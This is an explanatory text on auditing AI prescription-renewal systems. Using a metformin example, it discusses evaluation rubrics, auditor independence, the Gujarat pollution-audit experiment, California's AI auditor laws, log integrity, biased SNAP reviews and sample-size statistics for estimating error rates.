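*HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor test of the same name, for which three or more physicians wrote and repeatedly revised each rubric over three phases. The cases come from physicians' conversations with ChatGPT for Clinicians. The developers selected 525 of 15,079 candidates, deliberately making difficult cases about 3.5 times as common as in the full pool. In roughly a third of the selected cases, physicians were trying to make the model fail. *InclusionMed* (2026), which uses the test, reports a score adjusted for answer length, because length can influence automated grading.

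Even a carefully adjudicated rubric can fail if the evidence doesn't match it. *MDIA* (2026) reports that in 115 of the 525 conversations, the user refines the question in a second message, but the standard evaluation code keeps only the user's last message. The model therefore answers without context that the rubric depends on. An auditor would make the same mistake by giving reviewers this month's renewal request without the patient's history.

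Two results for ChatGPT for Clinicians show how much a figure depends on the criteria and the cases. On HealthBench Professional, which applies detailed rubrics to hard cases, it scored 59.0 and physicians' own answers scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Before release, OpenAI also asked doctors for a broad judgement on ordinary cases. They tried 6,924 conversations from their everyday work and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. OpenAI ran both exercises, so neither result is independent. The score of 59 also can't be used as an error rate, because it does not mean that 41% of the answers would harm a patient.

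### Judging by what was known or by what happened

The metformin criteria are *process criteria*, meaning that reviewers check whether the facts available at the time justified the recommendation. A renewal at an eGFR of 25 therefore fails even if the patient stays well. If earlier results were fine and a blood test shows an eGFR of 27 the day after a renewal, the renewal passes, although somebody should call the patient. The auditor also has to decide whose knowledge counts. If the clinic's calendar shows a scan tomorrow but the AI system can't access it, the renewal should probably still fail, because the clinic knew about the scan and chose not to give the system access to the calendar.

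With *outcome criteria*, reviewers check whether things turned out well. These can reveal problems that process criteria don't cover. *AI Monitoring*, an article from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, describes a model that predicted which heart failure patients would return to hospital. The model passed the usual statistical test of how well it ranked patients from low to high risk. An oversight committee then reviewed the patients it had flagged as high-risk and found that it was wrong about most of them.

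But a low hit rate can also mean that the warnings worked. Suppose a tool flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would return to hospital if nobody intervened. Nurses visit all 100 and prevent 40 of those 60 readmissions. The auditor sees 20 readmissions and concludes that 80 warnings were false, when the true number is 40. If the nurses had prevented only 10 readmissions, the same tool would have seemed right 50 times. The tool therefore looks less accurate when staff prevent more readmissions. IHI does not report whether staff acted on the flags in its example, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct warnings that helped staff prevent a readmission.

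A hospital can avoid this problem by running the tool for a while without showing anyone the warnings and counting readmissions. It could also withhold warnings for a random group of patients, but that is hard to defend if the visits are known to work. Otherwise, the auditor has to use process criteria and check whether each warning was reasonable given the patient's record.

Refusals create a different problem, because no one sees how a rejected job applicant would have done the job. Suppose an employer's system recommends 400 of 1,000 applicants, the employer hires all 400, and 360 of them do well. The employer may advertise a 90% success rate, but the system's accuracy across all 1,000 applicants could be anywhere between 36% and 96%. It judged 960 people correctly if all 600 rejected applicants would have done badly, and only 360 if all of them would have done well. More data about the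 people it accepted won't narrow that range.

The employer could hire a few rejected applicants at random to see how they do. This is expensive, and it would be dangerous for recommendations about who may fly a plane, for example. Process criteria are easier to use, because reviewers can check whether a refusal followed the rules without knowing what would have happened otherwise. In SNAP, for example, states draw a separate sample of households whose benefits they denied, suspended or ended, under eCFR's *Scope and purpose*. This shows whether the state applied its rules correctly to the people it turned away, but not whether those rules exclude people who need help.

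### Standards that conflict or change

FDA announced new metformin recommendations in April 2016 and noted a year later that the labels reflected them. Until the labels changed, some patients with reduced kidney function could have qualified for the drug under the announcement but not under the old label. FDA had told doctors to follow the latest recommendations, which settled the conflict. An auditor who finds that a hospital's policy contradicts an insurer's contract will seldom have such an instruction, and needs to decide which takes precedence before drawing the sample. Otherwise each reviewer will choose the standard they prefer, or the auditee will pick the more convenient one afterwards.

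SNAP has a rule for one such conflict. If a state correctly applies incorrect written policy from federal officials, the regulation in the eCFR excludes the resulting error from the review. This is fair to the state, but the household still receives the wrong amount. An auditor of recommendations should record such cases separately so that someone can correct the policy.

Standards also change in the middle of an audit period. SNAP reviewers exclude errors that result from applying a new federal rule during the first 120 days after states have to adopt it. A state that adopts the rule after the 120 days gets no allowance. For parts of the 2025 budget law, including changes to the exemptions from a work rule, the allowance ended on November 1, 2025. The Food and Nutrition Service (FNS), which runs SNAP, told states that it could not extend the allowance because the limit is set by law. After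 the lapse in federal funding that autumn, FNS separately issued a memorandum excluding cases in which states had used the wrong maximum benefit for November 2025, because circumstances had changed so quickly.

A grace period after a rule change gives staff time to learn, but it hides errors when they are probably most common. Suppose a system makes 4,000 recommendations under an old rule and gets 1% wrong, then makes 2,000 under a new rule and gets 9% wrong. The overall error rate is 3.7%. If the auditor excludes errors under the new rule, the published rate will be 1% or less, and outsiders won't know that 180 people received a wrong recommendation. It is better to judge each recommendation by the rule in force on its date and to publish both rates. The contract can still waive penalties for the first few months.

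### Combining criteria with expert judgement

Harmful recommendations can pass an audit when the criteria are too narrow. Meta could meet its targets for housing ads while showing them to fewer people in every group. In the metformin audit, suppose one doctor prescribes metformin and another prescribes Janumet, which also contains metformin. The patient's kidneys are healthy and the tests are recent, so both renewals pass every kidney criterion, but together they may give the patient too much of the drug. The auditor can add a criterion for duplicate prescriptions, but later audits will reveal other gaps.

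Many clinicians would rightly conclude from the patient who had been vomiting for four days that expert judgement can't be reduced to a checklist. A longer checklist would not have solved the problem. But experts should still use one, given how poorly their overall ratings agreed in the English hospitals. *Comparison of case note review methods for evaluating quality and safety* (2010) recommends combining explicit criteria with structured expert ratings and written comments. Hutchinson (2013) examined a more disciplined form of expert review, in which reviewers of hospital deaths write structured comments as well as giving scores. The comments let a second reviewer see the reason for a low score and dispute it.

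Tests of AI systems already combine software checks with rubric-based grading to some extent. PhysicianBench gives AI agents 100 tasks involving electronic health records, with 670 checkpoints. According to *InclusionMed*, software checks whether the agent left the record in the right state, and graders use rubrics to assess its reasoning and documentation. An agent succeeds only if it passes both.

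In an output audit, experts should give an overall judgement before seeing the checklist result, because the passes and failures could influence them. They also need to see recommendations that met every criterion. Sending them only the failures would save money, but they would know that the cases were suspect and would never see harmful recommendations that had passed.

Suppose reviewers check 400 metformin renewals and 12 fail a criterion. Experts object to 8 of the remaining 388. The auditor should report an error rate of 3% and, separately, that experts objected to another 2%, with their reasons. Adding the two would make the error rate depend partly on which experts the auditor hired. If several of the 8 objections concern duplicate prescriptions, the auditor can add a criterion for these in the next audit period, while still reporting the rate under the old criteria so readers can compare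 the two periods.

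## Choosing the auditor and securing the records

A clinic chain with good criteria for its metformin renewals still needs someone to apply them, most obviously a firm that the chain picks and pays. That firm will want the contract again next year, so it has a reason to be lenient. It also relies on the chain for records. A chain that wants a clean result can therefore choose a lenient auditor, hand over incomplete records, or both.

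### The terms of the appointment

The safest option is for someone other than the auditee to choose the auditor. A health department could keep a list of qualified firms and assign one to each clinic chain at random. A weaker option is to let the auditee propose a firm and the regulator approve it, as happened when Meta proposed Guidehouse and the Justice Department consented. Approval keeps out unqualified firms, but the auditee will still propose one it expects to get along with.

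Payment is harder, because patients, who benefit most from an audit of prescriptions, won't hire an auditor. If the clinics pay directly, they can withhold the fee or negotiate it down. The health department could instead charge every chain a levy based on its number of renewals and pay all the auditors from the proceeds. Brundage and colleagues want urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, along with standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

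An auditor who has to win the contract again every year is easy to pressure. One who stays for ten years may become too friendly with the staff, or stop looking in places where nothing was wrong before. A single term of three or four years, which the auditee can neither renew nor cut short, seems a reasonable compromise. It gives the auditor time to learn how the records work, although the next firm will have to start from scratch.

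The contract should also settle who owns the report. An auditee that owns it can choose to publish only good results. It can also interfere before the report is finished. Human rights groups accused Facebook executives of delaying and narrowing an assessment of the company's impact in India, according to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*. The auditor can prevent the worst of this by sending the same report to the auditee and the regulator on the same day. The auditee should still see a draft, because auditors make mistakes. A clinic should be able to point out that a reviewer misread the date of a blood test, for example, but not to negotiate over the conclusion.

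Finally, the auditor may do other work for the same client. A firm that earns $50,000 a year from auditing a clinic's AI system and $500,000 from advising the clinic on software would risk the larger sum with every harsh finding. If it also helped to set up the AI system, it would be checking its own work. The tie is even closer when reviewers work for the company whose system they review, as they do in Utah's programme for renewing prescriptions with AI.

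### When an audit only looks like one

The German Marshall Fund uses the term *audit-washing* for inadequate audits that falsely assure people a company is complying with laws or norms. One of its examples is a privacy assessment that Google submitted to the US Federal Trade Commission. The assessment suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against Google in several cases during the same period, some of which suggested that it had broken federal wiretapping law. Such assessments compare a company with its own goals, so it can do well on them and still do badly by everyone else's standards.

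Independence alone doesn't make an audit effective. In 2018 Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit from outside lawyers, who published an 89-page final report in 2020 and called the company's approach "too reactive and piecemeal". But the lawyers had no predetermined standard to apply and no power to make Facebook act, and the company said it would not make every change they wanted. The German Marshall Fund reasonably asks what it means to fail an audit when failure has no required consequences.

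### The experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to appoint auditors comes from a two-year experiment involving factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator.

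The rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certification for inaccurate reports. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, when a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 of them under the old system and changed four things for the other 233:

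- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they tied pay to how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

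Near the end, the colleges also took repeat readings at some of the plants under the old system, whose auditors did not expect it. Those auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the repeat readings found that only 41% were. The auditors had also reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, at 75–100% of it, compared with 19% in the repeat readings. A reading just below the limit is less likely to attract attention than a very low one.

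Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new arrangement cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so better auditors do not explain the difference.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the comparison plants. The fall came mostly from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is consistent with the regulator saving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The size of the effect is less certain, because a few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the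 effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14, though they think those readings were genuine.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. But Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If nobody repeats the readings, a plant can bribe even a well-paid auditor. If plants can still choose their auditor, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even when someone repeats some of the readings. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work.

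### What carries over to AI

Nearly the same conflict of interest applies here, and so does the warning about price. If an auditor has to review 400 renewals at 20 minutes each, the review takes about 133 hours and costs about $13,300 at $100 an hour, not including the time to write a report. A health department that receives a $5,000 bid should ask which renewals the bidder does not plan to review.

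Re-checks should work better for AI recommendations than for factory emissions, because a second reviewer can examine exactly the same renewal file as the first, whereas emissions may change in the ten days between two readings. If an auditor wrongly passes 10 of the 400 renewals and the health department re-checks a random 80, there is about a 90% chance that the 80 include at least one of the 10. The second reviewer shouldn't know the first one's answer, because agreeing with a colleague is easier than starting afresh.

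Paying auditors for accuracy is riskier. In Gujarat, the auditors and the people who checked their work measured the same pollutants with the same technology, but two doctors can honestly disagree about whether a patient's risks were properly assessed. An auditor who loses money for every disagreement will learn to predict the second reviewer's opinion instead of giving their own. It would be safer to tie pay only to factual criteria, such as whether the file contained a recent blood test, and to have a third reviewer settle disputes before anyone loses money.

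Some of the conditions in Gujarat may be hard to reproduce. There were 42 audit firms in the first year, enough to assign at random, but few firms may be able to audit a specialised medical system. The researchers raised the money for the central fund, so the experiment did not test whether companies would accept a levy. The regulator could cut off a plant's electricity and water, and had done so to about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment. A clinic that faces no consequences for a bad audit has much less reason to improve.

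AI audits are also harder because an auditor of past recommendations usually has to start with whatever the auditee recorded, whereas an auditor in Gujarat could put a probe in the chimney.

### California's new rules for auditors

On September 9, 2026, California's governor signed two laws that, according to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, form the first regulatory framework for AI auditors in the United States. One of them, AB 1405, creates a public registry. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in the state without registering.

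The text of the law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. This definition may not cover an audit of outputs alone, such as one that only compares renewals with a drug label. It would probably cover an audit that also examines the clinic's legally required review procedures.

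Registered auditors have to follow these rules on independence:

- They may not audit a company if they have a financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence or objectivity. A reasonable fee for the audit does not count as such a tie by itself.
- They may not evaluate a system or process that they materially helped to design, develop or run.
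- Nobody working on an audit may seek or accept a job with the auditee while the audit is going on.
- They may not assign a person who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the auditee with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

The auditor's report must cover the audit's scope and results, the evidence behind them, and any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. Where appropriate, it must also suggest remedies for deficiencies. The auditor must keep the report and supporting documents for at least 10 years. Licensed accountants can meet the independence and reporting rules by following their profession's standards instead, provided their report covers the required subject matter. Employees of an audit firm may report misconduct to the state without retaliation, and a firm that breaks the rules can lose its registration.

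These rules are sensible, but the auditee can still choose the auditor, pay the auditor and reappoint the same firm indefinitely. The report goes to the auditee, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it or require an outsider to re-check a sample of the auditor's work. An earlier draft on the CalMatters page would have barred auditors from taking a job with the auditee for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars this only during the audit, so an auditor can try to impress the auditee and start work there soon after the audit ends. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions.

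The second law, SB 813, creates a voluntary tier of *independent verification organizations* (IVOs), auditors that the state has recognised as expert in assessing AI risks. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state must develop the criteria by January 1, 2028. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. It must report every year to the state and the legislature on its methods and any funding changes that affect its independence.

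SB 813 does not require companies to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. A company may still want an audit, because if somebody sues it over harm from an AI system, an audit under one of the recognised standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This gives companies a good incentive to commission an audit, but also to find a friendly auditor. The ban on payment by result won't entirely remove that second incentive, because an auditor may still be lenient in the hope of being hired again. Duflo and colleagues give that hope as one likely reason for the false reports in Gujarat, where plants could also make payment depend on the reported results.

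On September 18, the governor issued Executive Order N-9-26, which brings some deadlines forward. The state must now publish the criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027. It must also open the registry in 2027, although the Mondaq summary gives both May 1 and December 1 as the deadline. By November 16, 2026, officials must report on whether more ambitious steps are feasible, including placing IVOs on site at frontier model developers. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step towards future audit requirements. That seems likely, since a registry of auditors is of little use if few companies have to hire one.

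### Records for reconstructing a recommendation

Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access. With *black-box* access, an auditor can send questions to a system and see its answers. With *white-box* access, the auditor can also inspect the model's internals, such as the numerical weights that determine its behaviour. *Outside-the-box* access covers documents, data and other information about how developers built the system and how an organisation uses it. An output audit depends mostly on outside-the-box access, because an auditor in October can't find out what the renewal system recommended to a patient in July by sending it new questions or inspecting the model's weights.

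By October, the patient's record may contain a bad blood test from September, which should not count against the July renewal. The clinic therefore has to keep a copy of the data the system was given in July, along with several other records.

| Record | What the clinic should keep | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The request, test results, drug list and notes, as the system received them | Reviewers judge the recommendation by information that arrived later |
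| Model version | The exact version and its settings | Nobody can tell whether errors began with an update |
| Prompt version | The written instructions given to the model on that date | The auditor blames the model for a badly worded instruction |
| Retrieved documents | The text of any guideline or policy that the system looked up | Nobody notices that the system was using an old drug label |
| Output | The original recommendation and any explanation shown to staff | A doctor's later correction hides the mistake |
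| Human action | Who accepted, changed or rejected the recommendation | The auditor can't tell which errors reached patients |
| Time | When each step happened, according to the same clock | Reviewers can't tell whether a test result arrived before the renewal |

A record that the system consulted the metformin guideline needs to specify the version, because somebody may have replaced the file since then. To save storage, the clinic can keep one dated copy of each version and note the version number beside each recommendation.

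The clinic also has to keep these records long enough. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep their own evidence for 10 years but sets no retention period for the auditee's logs. If a clinic deletes its logs after 90 days and the auditor comes every six months, the logs for about half of the audit period will be gone when the auditor arrives. If an audit reveals a fault that began two years ago, nobody will be able to identify the earlier patients it affected.

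An auditee may also be tempted to alter its records before an audit. To guard against this, the clinic can compute a *hash* of each day's log and send it to the auditor that evening. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. Months later, the auditor computes the hash again from the clinic's log and compares the two. A match shows that nobody has changed the log since the clinic sent the hash, but the log may have been inaccurate or incomplete from the start.

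### Testing whether the log is complete

The auditor can test whether the log is complete by comparing it with a count that someone else keeps for another purpose. For prescriptions, the obvious choice is the pharmacy's list of orders. If the clinic's log contains 9,600 metformin renewals for the audit period, and pharmacies received 10,000 orders for them from the clinic in the same months, the log is 400 short of the pharmacies' count.

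The auditor should match each order to a log entry, not just compare totals, because 50 missing records and 50 duplicates would cancel out. Suppose 9,500 orders match a log entry. Another 100 log entries have no order, and the clinic shows that patients cancelled these renewals before it sent them to a pharmacy. The remaining 500 orders have no log entry. Doctors' signatures and the clinic's appointment records confirm that doctors wrote 380 of them without using the AI system. The other 120 came from the AI system during a weekend when its logging software had failed.

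The true sampling frame therefore contains 9,720 renewals. Suppose 1% of the logged renewals, or 96, are wrong. The overall error rate is then between about 1%, if none of the missing 120 are wrong, and 2.2% (216 in 9,720), if all of them are. The auditor should try to recover the missing records, perhaps from the pharmacies and the patients' charts, and publish this range if it can't. It should not assume that the missing renewals resemble the rest, because a software failure that stops the logging may well affect the recommendations too.

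Pharmacy orders reveal renewals missing from the records, but not requests that the system refused or passed to a doctor, since those produce no order. To find those, the auditor needs a count of all incoming requests, such as those received through the patient website. Every request should end as a renewal, a referral, a refusal or a case still waiting. The auditor can check an insurer's claims in the same way. Bank payments confirm the approved claims, and hospitals' lists of submitted claims can reveal denials that the insurer left out.

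The second count has to be independent of the first. If the clinic produces both lists from the same database, one fault or deletion will affect both, and the lists will still match.

### How states biased their food-assistance reviews

A complete list of cases doesn't help much if the reviewers want a particular answer. The clearest example is SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, where states review a sample of their own benefit decisions. People made both the decisions and the reviews. The federal government paid bonuses to states with low or much improved error rates and could penalise states with high ones, so a state's reviews of its own work could earn or cost it money.

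Several states hired the same consultant to help lower their error rates. The Justice Department alleged that the consultant's advice biased the reviews. It said reviewers scrutinized cases that seemed to contain an error more than cases that seemed correct, looking for a reason to overturn the error finding or drop the case from the sample. The department also alleged that reviewers asked households leading questions.

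Suppose a state reviews 1,000 households and finds 60 wrong payments, an error rate of 6%. Reviewers then recheck only those 60 cases, find an excuse to clear 15, and drop another 15 as impossible to complete. The state now reports 30 errors in 985 cases, or about 3%, although no household has received a more accurate payment. Each change may look defensible on its own, because some of the original findings probably were mistaken. But the reported rate is biased downward because reviewers never rechecked the cases marked correct for missed errors.

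Federal staff were already re-checking some of the states' reviews, but this did not stop the practice. In 2015, the Agriculture Department's inspector general reported that the system was vulnerable to abuse because states had a financial interest in hiding errors. The department then examined every state's reviews and found problems with the data in 42 of 53 state agencies, counting territories and the District of Columbia. It published no national error rate for 2015 or 2016, and the rate for 2017 was 6.3%, up from 3.7% for 2014. Much of that increase probably reflects more honest reviewing, though some of it may be a real rise in errors.

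Starting in 2017, states settled with the Justice Department under the False Claims Act, a law against obtaining federal money by deception. Virginia paid about $7.2 million, Wisconsin almost $7 million, Texas $15.3 million and Florida $17.5 million.

An auditor of AI recommendations can guard against the same bias by applying the same procedure to every case. If reviewers give failures a second look, they should also give one to a random set of passes. The auditor should count how many initial passes and how many initial failures reviewers later drop from the sample. If they drop 2% of the passes and 25% of the failures, someone needs to explain why. Re-checks should sometimes start from the original evidence, because a second reviewer who sees only the first reviewer's file can't notice a document that the first reviewer left out.

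### Privacy and trade secrets

Patients did not agree to let strangers read their medical notes, and an AI company may not want a possible competitor to read its prompts. Both objections are legitimate, but an audited organization can also use them to keep embarrassing records from the auditor. Guidehouse, for example, had no records of individual users when it checked Meta's totals.

An auditor can draw a sample from 9,720 renewals with only a code, a date and a few facts about each one, such as the type of recommendation. The clinic then gives the auditor access to the full records of the 400 in the sample. It can replace names with codes, but it shouldn't remove everything that might identify someone. A reviewer who can't see a patient's age can't apply a criterion about elderly patients. The patient who had been vomiting for four days mentioned it in her renewal request, and a filter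 for identifying details might easily delete that.

The reviewers can also examine records where they are kept. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing certain material only to part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Clinics could do the same with a secure computer that lets reviewers read files but not copy them. Until the reviewers finish, the auditee should not be able to see which files they open, or it may start preparing explanations for the awkward ones. For a vendor's secret prompt, it may be enough for one team member to read it on site and confirm that it matches the version number in the log.

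Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive to share. This could work for a long company document, but it is a poor way to review a recommendation. If the summary leaves out the four days of vomiting, the renewal will look ordinary to the reviewer.

The audit report raises the same problem. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full version to companies' boards and executives, and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted version to the public. Under SB 813, an IVO that removes confidential details from its annual report must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. Audit reports could follow the same rule, as long as the public version still gives the error rates and sample size and lists any records the auditor asked for but did not get.

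## Deciding which recommendations to check, and how many

Reading all 9,720 metformin renewals in the clinic chain's log would take about 3,240 hours at 20 minutes each, so the auditor has to choose which ones to check. The right number depends on what the auditor wants to find out. A few hundred cases are enough to estimate an error rate of around 10%. Showing that severe errors occur in fewer than 1 renewal in 1,000 can take thousands of cases. An auditor who mainly wants to find severe errors, and doesn't need to estimate their rate, should search for them instead of sampling at random.

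### Estimating the error rate

The auditor freezes the list, has a computer pick 400 renewals at random, and gives those files to the reviewers. If 40 fail, the estimated error rate is 10%. Another random 400 would probably have given a slightly different figure, so the auditor also reports a margin of error:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

p is the error rate in the sample and n is the number of cases. The 1.96 makes this a 95% margin, so if the auditor repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true rate. For 40 errors in 400 cases, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400), or 2.9 percentage points, so the range is roughly 7% to 13%.

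To plan a sample, the auditor turns the formula around. For a margin of d, the number of cases is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

A margin of 1.5 points at a 10% error rate requires 1,537 cases, almost four times as many as before. An auditor who can't estimate the error rate in advance can assume 50%, which gives the largest sample. With a margin of 5 points, that sample is about 384 cases, the default in NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*, a tool from an Indian animal-disease institute. Guidehouse's threshold of 385 users in its checks on Meta comes from the same calculation, rounded up.

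A sample's precision depends much more on its size than on the length of the list it is drawn from. A sample of 400 from 9,720 renewals is about as precise as 400 from a million. Small organisations therefore have to submit a larger share of their recommendations. A clinic with only 500 renewals would have to submit about 218 of them for a margin of error of 3 percentage points.

The usual formula breaks down when errors are rare. With 2 errors in 400 cases, it gives a range from −0.2% to 1.2%, and with no errors it gives a margin of zero, as if the auditor had proved the system perfect. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, recommends Wilson's formula instead:

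range = (p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 2 errors in 400 this gives 0.1% to 1.8%, which is wide but at least possible.

Detecting a change takes more cases than many auditors would guess. NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives a formula for the number of cases needed to notice a rise from a known rate p₀ to a higher rate p₁, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the rise:

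n = ((1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²

In NIST's example, a product line's defect rate might rise from 10% to 20%. Detecting that rise takes 102 cases, or 112 with a small correction. Detecting a rise from 1% to 3% takes 366, or 416 with the correction. These figures assume the earlier rate is known. If the 1% is an estimate from last period's sample, the auditor needs roughly 840 cases in each period, so an auditor who samples 400 renewals each time will often miss a tripling of the error rate.

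### Showing that severe errors are rare

The metformin audit's limits allow severe failures, such as renewing the drug at an eGFR below 30, in no more than 0.1% of renewals. If the reviewers find none in their 400 cases, the auditor then has to work out how high the true rate could be without making that result surprising.

If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor looks for the rate U at which a clean sample would happen only 5% of the time:

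(1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

This U is the 95% upper bound. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the 3/n version, for groups of more than 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular disaster in their own patients. With 400 clean renewals, the bound is about 0.75%, more than seven times the limit. The clinic may be well within the limit, but 400 renewals are too few to show it.

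The same equation gives the sample size for any limit. A limit of 1% requires 299 error-free cases, and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the second figure under two conditions. The cases must be independent of one another, and the auditor must fix the number of cases before seeing any results, because stopping when the results look good requires a different method.

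Reviewing 2,995 renewals would take about 1,000 hours and cost about $100,000 at $100 an hour. The auditor would need only about 2,500 here, because the sample would cover a quarter of the list. That is still far more than most clinics would pay to have reviewed.

A good system may also fail the test. If its true rate of severe errors is 0.05%, half the limit, the chance of finding none in 2,995 cases is only 22%. If the auditor finds one, they need about 4,740 cases in total to show that the rate is below 0.1%. A body that sets a limit of 0.1% should expect that only systems far below it are likely to pass.

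Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, offers another way to judge clean results, by how well they separate a worse system from a better one. In a test of 520 cases, a system that fails 1% of the time is about 14 times less likely to produce a clean result than one that fails 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is good evidence for the better system. When the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the worse system produces a clean result 59% of the time and the better one 77%, so the test hardly helps to tell them apart, even though the worse system still fails twice as often.

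All of this assumes that the reviewers notice every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to evidence on the harms of treatments, tells readers who see a claim of zero events to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. The same question applies to reviews of renewals, because those reviewers overlook errors too.

The metformin audit has five limits, one for each kind of failure. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns that separate 95% bounds on many criteria do not give 95% confidence in all of them together. With five independent bounds, the chance that all five hold could be as low as 77%. An auditor can fix this by dividing the permitted 5% risk among the bounds, as *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) does for ten targets at 0.5% each. If each of the five bounds gets 1% of the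 risk, showing that a failure rate is within a 1% limit takes 459 cases without a failure instead of 299. An auditor who announces only pass or fail, and passes the system only if every bound is within its limit, doesn't need this correction, because a system that breaks any one limit still has at most a 5% chance of passing.

### Finding severe errors

If 0.1% of the 9,720 renewals are severe errors, there are about ten of them. The chance that a random sample of n cases contains at least one is

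1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which for 400 cases is about 33%. Two times out of three, the auditor will therefore see none of the ten. An auditor who wants to help those patients should look where the errors are likely to be.

A computer can search the test-result field in every record for an eGFR below 30, so nobody has to sample for these errors. But it may not find results that exist only in scanned letters from other hospitals. Suppose 1,500 of the renewals are for patients with such letters, and the auditor is confident that any remaining severe errors are among them. To show that there are fewer than ten, the auditor has to show that the error rate in this group is below 10 in 1,500, or 0.67%. That takes 448 clean cases instead of 2,995. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* makes the same argument about systems that select items from a large collection. Any relevant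 items they miss must be among the ones they excluded, so an audit for misses only needs to look there. The saving depends on the auditor being right about where errors can occur, and a small random sample from the other 8,220 renewals is an easy way to check that.

Another approach is to choose recommendations using a score for how confident the AI system is in each one. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) studies rules that use such a score to send some decisions to a human. The rules aim to keep unchecked wrong decisions below a set share of all decisions, while checking as few as possible. This is useful for an operator that wants to catch mistakes before they reach patients. But an auditor who reads only low-confidence renewals will learn nothing about errors the system makes with high confidence, so some of the cases should always come from the rest of the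 list.

### Setting a pass mark

The body that commissions an audit often mainly wants to know whether the system is acceptable. Factories have long answered this question about their goods by *acceptance sampling*, in which an inspector takes n items from a batch and accepts the batch if no more than c are defective. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* describes the two possible mistakes. The *producer's risk* is the chance of rejecting a batch that is good enough, and the *consumer's risk* is the chance of accepting one that is not.

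Suppose the health department regards 2% minor errors as good enough and 5% as unacceptable. The auditor checks 200 renewals and passes the system if no more than 5 are wrong. The chance of passing is the sum of the chances of finding 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 errors:

P(pass) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to c

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases from n. The table gives the result for three different pass marks.

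| Most errors allowed in 200 cases | Chance of passing with 2% errors | Chance of passing with 5% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43% | 1% |
| 5 | 79% | 6% |
| 7 | 95% | 21% |

With a pass mark of 5, a good system fails about one time in five. Raising the mark to 7 nearly solves that problem, but a bad system then passes about one time in five. Lowering it to 3 fails almost every bad system, but also more than half of the good ones. With only 200 cases, no pass mark makes both risks small. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, gives the standard values as 5% for the producer's risk (failing a good system) and 10% for the consumer's risk (passing a bad one). Checking 308 cases with a pass mark of 10 would meet both.

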